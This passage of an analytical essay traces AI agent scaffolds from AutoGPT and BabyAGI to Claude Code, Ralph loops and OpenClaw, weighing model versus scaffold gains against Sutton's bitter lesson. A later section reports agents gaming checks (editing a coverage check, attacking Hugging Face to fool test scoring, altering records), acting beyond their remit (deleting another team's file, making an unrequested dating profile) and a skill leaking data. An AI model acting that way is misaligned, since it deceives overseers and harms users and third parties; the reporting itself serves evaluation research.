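SWE-agent had helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal in 2024, but some models now did worse with it than with the general-purpose scaffold. Newer models may not need help designed around GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes. Other scaffolds still helped nearly every model. On ScienceAgentBench, models were consistently cheaper to run and more accurate with a scaffold that had them run their code and correct their own errors.

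The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports a separate case from July 2026, in which the complete Leni system, an agent system for businesses, beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points on a spreadsheet benchmark and by about 15 on GAIA. Checking the results added only 1.5 points. Most of the gain came from the scaffold, the routing of tasks between models, and specialist models. The comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the specialist models had their own training, as did the small models that advised GPT-4 in Yang and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

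### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement. Suppose two scaffolds both let a model complete 60% of a set of tasks, one for \$1 per task and the other for \$100. METR's comparison would show no difference, because it measures only success within a generous token limit. Gundlach and colleagues would find a hundredfold difference. For a company that runs agents all day, the saving may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Cost matters less in explaining why AutoGPT failed, because although its users did complain about the bill, spending more wouldn't have got them a finished website.

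Including cost in the equation also affects how much of the result is attributed to the model. Better models tend to be more expensive, so the cost term captures some of their advantage, and the model terms can explain only the rest.

The structure of the data may also favour scaffolds. HAL uses most of its specialist scaffolds on only one benchmark each, so the term for each of these scaffolds only has to fit results on that benchmark, while the term for each model has to fit its results on all the benchmarks. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at browsing, its term averages the two and misses much of its effect. Gundlach and colleagues put the benchmarks into the equation first because they knew that scaffolds and benchmarks overlap, but that doesn't remove this asymmetry.

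Scaffolds made for one benchmark can also be overfitted to it, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. In an extreme case, Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all the results of one scaffold, written for a test of airline customer service, because data had leaked into the agent and invalidated its scores. METR's tasks come from dozens of families, so a trick that works on one kind of task has little effect on the overall result.

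The measured gain from a specialist scaffold also depends on how good the scaffold it is compared with is. Gundlach and colleagues measured most differences against the same general-purpose scaffold, and they point out that a weaker baseline would have made the alternatives look even better. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with loops it had been improving for years.

HAL's models are mostly from late 2024 and 2025. When the models in a sample are fairly similar, differences between scaffolds account for more of the variation, even if the scaffolds are no better than usual. A change of scaffold that doubled the time horizon would outweigh the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, a factor of about 1.5, but it would equal only one of the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Adding GPT-4 to HAL would probably make the model terms much more important. Gundlach and colleagues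 say their data don't cover enough time to show how scaffolds have improved.

None of these studies put the original GPT-4 into Claude Code or Codex, so $P(m_0, s_1)$ remains the least known of the mixed cases. METR tested something close to it. Its 3.5-minute estimate for GPT-4 comes from a loop considerably better than AutoGPT's, with a context window four times as large, and GPT-4 still failed at most tasks longer than a few minutes. Codex is a fairly simple loop, so it probably wouldn't have given GPT-4 a time horizon of hours.

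**Training inside a scaffold.** The effects of the model and the scaffold are harder to separate when a developer trains a model in the scaffold its customers will use. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research results. They speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit them. Their data can't establish this, and METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5 on its own tasks. METR also tested Codex with the general GPT-5 model instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might use that scaffold much better, but it doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon.

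Du, Jiang and colleagues trained a model separately in three coding scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8, largely because the model improved most in the scaffold where it had started worst. They did only one training run per scaffold, so some of that could be chance. But if the pattern holds, comparisons of scaffolds around a finished model will tend to find small differences partly because training has already made up for some of the scaffolds' weaknesses.

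## What became of task lists, self-prompting and vector memory

A recent model can do hours of work in METR's ReAct loop, which has no vector database and no separate call for inventing tasks. AutoGPT's developers dropped their vector databases within months of the launch. But to-do lists, stored notes and helper agents came back in the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, usually as tools the model can call when needed.

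### How AutoGPT gave up its databases

At first, AutoGPT could store its memories in a local file or in a Pinecone, Milvus, Redis or Weaviate database. In May 2023 one of its maintainers, Reinier van der Leer, asked on GitHub what value the extra options added, according to RogerWoods in *AutoGPT gives up vector databases, Do we still need them?*. He wanted to keep only the local file and then try to write a new version for Redis. Some developers agreed that a good enough local store would make the others unnecessary.

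According to the *Memory* page of AutoGPT's documentation, however, the maintainers removed all four databases because work on the memory system had made them incompatible. They left open whether to bring any of them back.

RogerWoods guesses that the databases were not worth running and maintaining. That is plausible, because a typical run stored too few passages to need a database. But this argument is about convenience, and the maintainers gave no evidence that agents succeeded more often without the databases.

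AutoGPT still kept its vectors, in a JSON file, so the method of retrieval outlasted the databases. The program erased its "long-term memory" every time it started, unless the user chose Redis and changed a setting.

By 2024 the agent no longer used this memory code, and AutoGPT's developers deleted it. They also deleted separate modules for planning, memory and abilities, which were left over from an abandoned redesign (a "failed re-arch"). They kept a component that records the agent's past actions.

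AutoGPT had meanwhile become a platform for building agents. The company behind it raised \$12 million in October 2023, and its developers moved much of the shared code into a toolkit called Forge. *Memory Integration*, the outline of a Forge tutorial, covers adding short-term and long-term memory to an agent and testing it with the project's benchmark. Developers using Forge could now choose what kind of memory their agent needed.

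### BabyAGI's second version

Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI to an archive in September 2024 and started again. In the new README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he concluded from his attempts to expand the program that a general agent should start as "the simplest thing that can build itself".

The new BabyAGI keeps a database of functions, which are small pieces of code that each do one job. Suppose the user asks for the day's score from the sports network ESPN, sent to an email address. The program then goes through these steps:

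1. It checks whether a stored function already does this.
2. If none does, the model divides the job into smaller parts that might be useful again, such as fetching a page and sending an email.
3. The model writes a function for each missing part and combines them.
4. The program stores the new functions for later requests.

In a second mode, the model practices on tasks it invents. Given the description "a sales person at an enterprise SaaS company", it makes up several requests such a person might make and writes functions to handle them. The original program also invented tasks, but they only produced more text. In this mode, they produce code that the agent can run later, much like the tools FRIDAY wrote for itself.

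Nakajima drew his conclusion from experience and published no test of the new version alongside it. He called the self-building features experimental and the code they produce minimal, and noted that he had never worked as a developer. By May 2025, nobody had updated the main code for six months.

### To-do lists the model can edit

Task lists returned in Claude Code. *Lessons from Building Claude Code* (2026) summarizes an account of the product's tools that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who worked on it, published in February 2026. Early versions had a tool called TodoWrite that the model used to keep a list of its tasks. According to *Seeing Like an Agent*, a set of notes on Shihipar's article, the scaffold inserted a reminder every five turns because the model otherwise forgot what it had to do. LangChain had suggested in 2023 that a written plan might help a model remember its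 tasks.

As the models improved, reminders about the task list began to do harm. Blockchain News reported that Claude treated the list as fixed instead of changing it when circumstances changed. METR suspected something similar when Opus 4.5 submitted a poor solution and seemed reluctant to untick items it had already marked as done.

Anthropic replaced TodoWrite with Task tools once its models reached about the ability of Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's documentation, the new tools let the model add an item, change its status or read the list back, whereas TodoWrite replaced the whole list on every call. The model can also record that one task depends on another, share the list with helper agents and delete tasks. BabyAGI's prompt, by contrast, included the instruction "Do not remove any tasks". The Anthropic team's own account of what worked is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.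 Codex's prompt also includes instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

Helper agents survived too. AutoGPT's model could start and message other GPT agents, and Claude Code's model can start what Anthropic calls subagents. Claude Code's instructions, a copy of which was published in *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code* (calvinfo, 2025), recommend using a subagent when a search is unlikely to find the right match in the first few tries. The subagent reads the results and returns only what it found, which leaves more room in the main agent's context window.

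AutoGPT's prompt ruled out "user assistance", but Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and the loop stops until the user answers. Piltch had wanted something like this in 2023. Anthropic needed three attempts to make it work. The first added questions to an existing tool, which confused the model. The second asked for a special text format, which was unreliable because Claude added sentences or left out options, a problem familiar to AutoGPT's developers. The third, a separate tool with its own menu, worked.

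The fixed prompt has also shrunk. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%. Anthropic no longer considered adding examples good practice for models such as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and lists of prohibitions could worsen results. AutoGPT's prompt had consisted largely of such rules.

### Notes in files, and what is left of vector search

Claude Code's search changed in a similar way. It first used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the scaffold looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Anthropic then moved to "progressive disclosure", in which the model starts with a little information and opens more files as it needs them. AutoGPT used a similarity score to select which old passages the model would see, whereas the model can now choose a file name or search term itself, look at the result and try another.

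A plain file also keeps a memory available when it doesn't resemble the query. If an agent writes "this site refuses downloads" in a notes file and the scaffold loads the file at every start, the warning will be there on step 40 even if the recent messages don't mention the site. But the file takes up space in the context window every time, so somebody has to keep it short.

Vector search is still useful when the notes are too long for that. Claude's context window now holds 200,000 to a million tokens, but a medium-sized codebase and a few weeks of discussion can come to tens of millions, according to Stanford CS145's *Giving AI Agents a Long Memory*. Each new session also starts empty, so an agent that helped build a login system on Monday might call a function in it on Tuesday that doesn't exist.

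Several add-ons for coding agents therefore keep a searchable store on the user's computer. One is QMD, a weekend project by Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke. It combines keyword search with vector search, then uses a language model to rank the results. Keyword search is better for finding the exact name of a function, while vector search is better when the wording differs, such as when a question about "token refresh" should find a note about how long a session lasts. These tools use SQLite, a small database that runs inside another program and keeps everything in one file, so they don't need a separate database server like the ones AutoGPT removed.

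### "Run it again" loops

Claude Code normally stops when it has a question or thinks it has finished. In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a way around this, named after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form it is one line of Bash:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

This sends the same file of instructions to a new Claude Code session, waits for the session to end, and does it again forever. Most of the design is in the instructions. In the version that Huntley describes in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, one cycle goes like this:

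1. The model starts with an empty context window and reads the specifications and a to-do list called *fix_plan.md*.
2. It picks the most important item, and only that one.
3. It has subagents search the code, in case an earlier session has already done the work.
4. It writes the code and runs the tests for the part it changed.
5. When the tests pass, it updates the to-do list and saves the new version of the code. It also writes anything it has learned about running the project into another file, *AGENT.md*.
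6. The session ends and the script starts the next one.

The resemblance to BabyAGI is close, but the model has much more to work with.

| | BabyAGI, 2023 | Ralph loop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | Three calls to the model | A whole session of a coding agent, with many actions |
| Choice of task | First item on a list that a separate call has reordered | Whichever item the model considers most important |
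| Record of earlier work | Names of up to five finished tasks | To-do list, notes and the code itself |
| Check on the result | None | Compiler and tests |
| End | When a person stops it | When a person stops it |

Huntley starts each cycle with an empty context window because he finds that results get worse as the window fills up, even though he has about 170,000 tokens to work with. Starting empty also removes the model's earlier mistakes from its prompt. Sinha and colleagues found that these mistakes make further ones more likely.

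Huntley used the loop to build CURSED, a new programming language. He launched it that September, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), with a standard library and a compiler written in CURSED itself. Some of the old failures remained. The model would search the code, wrongly conclude that a feature was missing and write it a second time. It often produced placeholder code, even when the prompt forbade this in capital letters. Some mornings the code no longer compiled, and Huntley had to choose between reverting to an earlier version and writing new prompts to fix it.

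Huntley also often threw out the to-do list and had the model write a new one. He watched the output for bad habits and changed the prompt to correct them. He made at least one mistake himself, defining the same keyword in two conflicting ways in a specification, and noticed only after a month. So although the loop ran overnight by itself, a skilled programmer was supervising the project as a whole. His claim that the method could replace most outsourcing of new software goes well beyond this evidence.

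Dex, who works on tools for coding agents, had mixed results with loops. At a hackathon in August 2025, a loop that he and a colleague left running overnight produced six code repositories. Another loop spent six hours tidying a messy codebase. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but it was never merged because other people had changed the same code in the meantime. A third loop built a personal productivity tool from specifications that a model had written and Dex had hardly read. The specifications were "way off base", and the tool was too.

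Loops that run for too long can still go off task. Huntley calls this "overbaking", and in one case it produced support for post-quantum cryptography that nobody had asked for. BabyAGI had done much the same when it planned graphs after it had already finished a weather report.

The largest documented run of this kind is from February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put Claude in a simple loop, which he compared to Ralph, so that it wouldn't stop to wait for a person. He had 16 agents running Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reported that the agents worked in parallel on one shared codebase and coordinated their changes.

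The compiler could build a version of the Linux kernel and several large open-source databases. It also had faults that Carlini couldn't fix, including the lack of a 16-bit x86 compiler, according to *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about \$20,000, or roughly \$10 a session. That is close to the estimated \$10.50 for a 50-step run of AutoGPT with GPT-4, but these sessions together produced 100,000 lines of working code.

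Both the model and the set-up mattered. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini wrote that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites. But he also had to design tests and feedback that kept the agents on track without him. A compiler suits this method unusually well because a program can check much of the work, which it can't do for a business plan, AutoGPT's original task.

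Anthropic has also built more elaborate versions. In one, an agent turned a specification into a task list, and a second agent implemented one feature at a time and left files for the next session. A later design has a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner and generator do roughly what BabyAGI's calls did, but BabyAGI had no evaluator, so it could continue after it had finished.

The outer loop may soon be unnecessary. Najt (2026) wrote in March that scaffolds were increasingly good at continuing until a task was done. Dex would probably reply that this overlooks the loop's other purpose, which is to divide the work into small pieces, each with a fresh context window. He made the same complaint about Anthropic's official Ralph plugin, which he thought concentrated on running forever.

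### OpenClaw

Ralph loops are mostly for programmers. OpenClaw is closer to the general assistant that AutoGPT's users had hoped for. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published this open-source agent in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, calls a model such as Claude or GPT, and takes requests through messaging apps. Its "skills" are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, compared with about 161,000 for AutoGPT after a year, though stars only measure interest.

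Small businesses have used OpenClaw to research possible customers and check websites. It needs access to email, calendars and other accounts to be useful, so its mistakes can have consequences outside the conversation. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening possible matches. Cisco's security researchers found a third-party skill that sent out data without the user's knowledge. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

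### From losing the goal to cheating

Luo's agent had enough access and ability to do something he hadn't asked for, rather than get stuck. A coding example from AI Hero is less dramatic but probably more typical. A programmer wanted tests for every command in a piece of software. After three cycles, a Ralph loop reported that it had covered all the "user-facing" commands. It had skipped the commands labelled internal and set the coverage check to ignore them, although the programmer used those commands himself. AutoGPT in 2023 also reported work it hadn't done, but this agent changed the check so that the incomplete work would pass.

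The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this kind of behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI used another language model to find the cheating and expects that some went undetected.

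One of the tests was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. BabyAGI was also given impossible tasks, such as setting up food banks, but it only wrote about them. An agent that can recover from obstacles can also treat a rule or a fault in the test as an obstacle to get around.

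More capable models didn't cheat more often in AISI's tests, and AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers trained them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also shows very large differences. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows five of the 20 models.

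| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also describes one of the runs. An agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

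Nobody measured cheating like this in 2023, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the rate has risen. GPT-4o had already passed an automated check in 2024 without doing the task. What agents can accomplish once they start to cheat has changed more clearly. Even so, METR's catalogue of *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only five incidents in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in those five effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

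A much larger incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated it on OpenAI's premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

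The agent that started the message board had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Others joined within hours, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. Most were targeting the scoring program, and they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

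AutoGPT's agents had trouble remembering a goal for 50 steps, whereas OpenAI's agents pursued theirs for days and shared what they had learned on a message board. The main model was an internal one that Greenblatt and his colleagues call the "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators saw mostly transcripts from a single week, which OpenAI supplied, and they didn't examine the company's safeguards.

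## Whether the episode supports the bitter lesson

Anyone who reads this history as another case of Sutton's lesson needs an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The scaffolds of 2023 built in people's ideas about how to plan and remember.
2. Those scaffolds stalled.
3. Agents later managed long tasks mainly because developers trained models with more computation.
4. So the episode repeats what happened in chess and Go.

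The episode is close to the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" but the gains later run out. The early gains are missing here, because AutoGPT's loop hardly raised GPT-4's score on GAIA.

### What the 2023 scaffolds built in

BabyAGI fixed the order of work in advance. AutoGPT required a plan in every reply and used a similarity score to choose the model's memories. These are examples of what Sutton warns against, "building in how we think we think", so the first premise is true of these parts.

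AutoGPT's loop contained no knowledge of business or cooking, and it would run as long as the user paid. Sutton's essay recommends search, which also uses computation while a program runs. One could therefore call AutoGPT a clumsy attempt to follow the lesson.

But Sutton favours methods that get *better* with more computation, and AutoGPT only got longer. Suppose an agent solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If a reliable test can recognize a correct answer, the chance that 20 attempts produce one is

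$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Without the test, the program can't choose between its 20 answers, and a random pick is still right 5% of the time. AutoGPT and BabyAGI neither compared alternatives nor tested results. So the objection is half right, because the developers were willing to use computation but their loops couldn't turn it into better answers.

Scaffolds that search properly can add real ability. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a scaffold and still be unable to represent the computation the steps perform together. The paper also reports a test of training the model to reason for longer instead. On modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, the trained model matched and eventually beat a model that combined shorter reasoning with a search guided by a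 checker. Both used extra computation at run time, but the trained model directed that computation itself. The test covered arithmetic rather than agent tasks, though reasoning models such as o1 were also trained to reason for longer.

The plain agent loop survived, so the episode refuted only some of what people built in. This is only a weak objection to the bitter lesson, because Sutton allows some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and he counts them as evidence for the lesson. The agent loop assumes about as little. An agent acts, sees what happened and acts again, which is also the starting point of reinforcement learning.

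The objection is stronger against the to-do lists, notes and helper agents that came back in Claude Code, because those reflect how people organize work. But the model now decides when to use them. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Procedures that a program imposed on GPT-4 worked badly, and some of the same ideas later worked well when they were optional.

### Whether scaffolds stalled, or only AutoGPT

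AutoGPT was built hastily and became famous within two weeks. METR's much simpler loop did better with the same model, so some of AutoGPT's failures came from poor engineering, and AutoGPT doesn't represent what careful designers could do.

Careful designers did much better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they ranged from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, another scaffold for fixing bugs, a difference of 20 points. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in a version of SWE-agent with extra tools raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, or 24 points. Scaffold design was clearly still improving when people were using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since it could raise scores nearly as much as switching to a much newer model.

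*ReCreate* (2026) makes a similar case with GPT-4o. The best of five scaffolds solved 147 issues, while the five together solved 184, and only 52 issues were solved by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed and another solved as ability that a better scaffold could recover. Part of this gap is probably luck, because a model picks its tokens partly by chance, and five runs of one scaffold would also solve more issues together than a single run.

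The advantage shrinks with newer models. According to the same survey, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in the much more complex OpenHands. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, suggests that success rises with a scaffold's complexity, but by less and less, and that a minimal scaffold with a strong model already achieves much of the gain. It offers this as an intuition to test.

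The best answer to the complaint about AutoGPT is therefore to replace it with SWE-agent as the example. SWE-agent's designers added remedies for GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes, which helped at first, but later models did better without most of them than GPT-4 Turbo had with them. This history resembles that of computer Go much more closely than AutoGPT's does, although it covers only one kind of work and about two years.

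### How much of the improvement came from training

Time horizons show that newer models do far better in simple loops. They don't show how large the model's contribution is compared with the scaffold's. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated both from 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, using submissions from October 2023 to September 2026. If $P$ is the chance that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ solves task $j$, the statistical model is, in simplified form,

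$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta_{ms} - b_j.$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the model's contribution, $\gamma_s$ is the scaffold's, and $b_j$ is the difficulty of the task. $\delta_{ms}$ is how much better or worse the model and scaffold do together than expected from their separate contributions. It also includes the effects of luck and unrecorded differences between runs.

Most of the data can't separate these terms, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which 10 models and 10 scaffolds overlapped. For a task that an agent has a 50% chance of solving, the last column of the table gives the chance after an improvement of one standard deviation in the model, the scaffold or the match between them.

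| Source of the difference | Share of variation | Range of uncertainty | Chance of success rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 81% | 54–93% | 91% |
| Scaffold | 14% | 2–39% | 72% |
| Particular pair | 5% | 2–14% | 64% |

Bulut's estimated variance for the model is 5.11, so one standard deviation is $\sqrt{5.11} \approx 2.26$, and $1/(1+e^{-2.26}) \approx 0.91$. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

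These shares depend on which systems people happened to submit. Scaffolds would have a larger share in a sample with more scaffolds as bad as AutoGPT, or with models closer in ability, like the one Gundlach and colleagues used.

An experiment on scientific tasks comes closer to testing whether a better procedure could have made an older model succeed. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model in two simple scaffolds. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. The scaffold's small share isn't surprising, since the two scaffolds were so alike.

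They also put part of an earlier successful run into the agent's prompt, which is more help than any general scaffold could give. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training a program to predict a chemical property, one or two correct steps were enough to improve the results. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the agents improved only when the prompt contained nearly the whole solution. A scaffold can prompt a model to follow a procedure it is already able to carry out, but is little help if the model can't work out how to continue.

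Developers now build models and scaffolds to work with each other, so any split of the credit is partly arbitrary. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in an agent from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored 26% in that agent and 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. *DCAS* (2026) found similar gaps among fine-tuned models, even between scaffolds that share the same basic loop, and attributes them to different conventions for planning. Its remedy is to train the model to plan, but this moves an idea from the scaffold into the weights, where it is then measured as the model's ability in later tests.

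Suppose an old model solves 5% of tasks in an old scaffold and 15% in a new one, while a new model solves 50% in the old scaffold and 75% in the new one. Changing both adds 70 percentage points. The new model accounts for 45 of those points if the model changes first and 60 if the scaffold changes first. No calculation can determine which figure is correct, so the credit can't be divided exactly, but most of it belongs to the model in either case (64% or 86%).

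Reinforcement learning on agent runs needs tasks, tests and defences against cheating, and people design most of them. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, similarly argues in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that human experts remain the bottleneck because they have to decide which artificial training data are any good.

The usual reply distinguishes what to achieve from how to achieve it. People wrote the rules of Go, including what counts as winning, but AlphaGo Zero didn't learn its strategy from people. Software tests likewise define a working fix without showing how to find one. I think this reply works for the reward, but not for the examples that models imitate before reinforcement learning starts. Qu and colleagues' web-search agent gained more from imitation than from reinforcement learning, and the model it imitated had itself started from human text.

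The weakest part of the third premise is the phrase "with more computation". In Du, Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the choice of training tasks determined whether the agent improved at all, and AI companies don't publish how much of each model's improvement came from computation, data or better methods. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton allows for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. The training methods of 2026 may well meet that condition, but the experiments on agents mostly show that training works, not how far the results keep improving as computation grows.

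### Sutton's own view of language models

The conclusion also assumes that training a language model is the kind of method Sutton had in mind. Many researchers take this for granted. Sutton himself isn't so sure, according to a post by Karpathy that MarketNews reprinted.

Sutton explained his doubts to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. In the interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that language models are a way of using massive computation, "up to the limits of the Internet". But he added that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and that would put language models on the losing side of a future bitter lesson. He gave these reasons:

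- A language model mimics people. It learns to predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen.
- It has no goal. Predicting the next token doesn't count as one, because the prediction changes nothing in the outside world.
- Without a goal, no response is right or wrong. Sutton calls this a lack of "ground truth", and concludes that text can't give a model prior knowledge, because there is nothing to check the knowledge against.
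- It doesn't learn on the job. If something unexpected happens, the model doesn't change. The world is too big for developers to teach everything in advance, including what a particular client likes.

Patel replied that learning from text gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it gets some answers right and can improve through training on experience. Sutton accepted that people can begin with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but said that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into the first approach. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof, which he thought was closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

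Sutton's points about goals and ground truth fit a base model well. They fit a coding agent less well if developers have trained it on whether its programs pass their tests, because that agent acts, sees the consequences and gets a reward. The evidence on reinforcement learning supports Patel's view of the starting point, since a model that never succeeds gives the training nothing to reinforce. A summary of Patel's later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), reports that he compared human text to fossil fuels, which are limited but were needed to get to the next stage. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has already given them much of what they need.

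The complaint that agents don't learn on the job still stands. Their weights don't change as they work, so today's scaffolds have them keep notes in files. Sutton told Patel that a system that keeps learning would store such information in its weights. If he's right, the notes file is another hand-built substitute for learning, and it may eventually be dropped, as AutoGPT's vector databases were.

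In the later interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They show what scaling can do, and he expects them to show how reliance on human knowledge eventually holds a system back. He now has a commercial interest in this view through Oak Lab, which is pursuing an alternative to that reliance, though he held the view long before. By his standard, a more general method has so far beaten a less general one in this episode, but the winning method still relies on a good deal of human knowledge.

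### History, cause and forecast

The argument in premises runs together three claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

In software, there is good evidence that agents went from getting stuck in elaborate hand-written procedures in 2023 to finishing long tasks in simple loops by 2026. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit even from scaffolds that developers had tuned for their own models. But this history doesn't establish what caused the improvement.

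The causal claim is that training produced most of the gain. The experiments that trained a model and left its scaffold alone support this directly, and Bulut's estimate also supports it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reports similar evidence from a comparison called Exgentic, in which the choice of model explained more of the variation than the agent's architecture did. I accept the claim for success rates on tasks with checkable answers, but it's much weaker for token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

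The forecast is that scaffolds will matter less as models improve, and here the evidence conflicts. The narrowing gap on SWE-bench Verified supports it. The best evidence against it comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, who ran five models in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the plain loop.
- A planner, an actor and a rater, which divide the task, carry it out and judge the progress.
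- A planner followed by an executor. The model writes a complete plan without using any tools, and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The results contradicted Starace's preregistered prediction that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. On GAIA's Level 2 questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Three years after BabyAGI, both Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in scaffolds with a separate planning stage.

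Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. The ReAct agents had a different set of web tools from the others, so planning alone doesn't account for it. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to control costs, so the separate planning step could be replacing planning that the models would normally do themselves. Even so, the result is a good reason not to extrapolate from SWE-bench to all other tasks.

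Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* considers the opposite hypothesis, that a capable enough model could write useful procedures for itself, and links it to Sutton's essay. An intermediate possibility is that scaffolds stay but people stop designing them. *ReCreate* proposes having a program search for better scaffolds, which would apply Sutton's advice to the scaffold. *Harness Engineering* describes one such system that began with only a command line and evolved its own scaffold, reaching 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The hand-written Mini-SWE-agent has reached about 74%, so the automatic method has not yet shown an advantage on that benchmark.

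Sutton supports the forecast less than his readers do. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems do the research, Sutton called it an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. Nielsen had also concluded that the lesson is a heuristic to keep in mind, and that one has to find out case by case whether it applies. He pointed out that nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system. Agents also depend on ordinary software, such as the command line, compilers and test programs, and nothing in the episode suggests that training will replace it.

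### The missing experiment

A proper test would run both old and new models in both old and new scaffolds on the same tasks. Existing results cover only some of these combinations, and they come from different tests.

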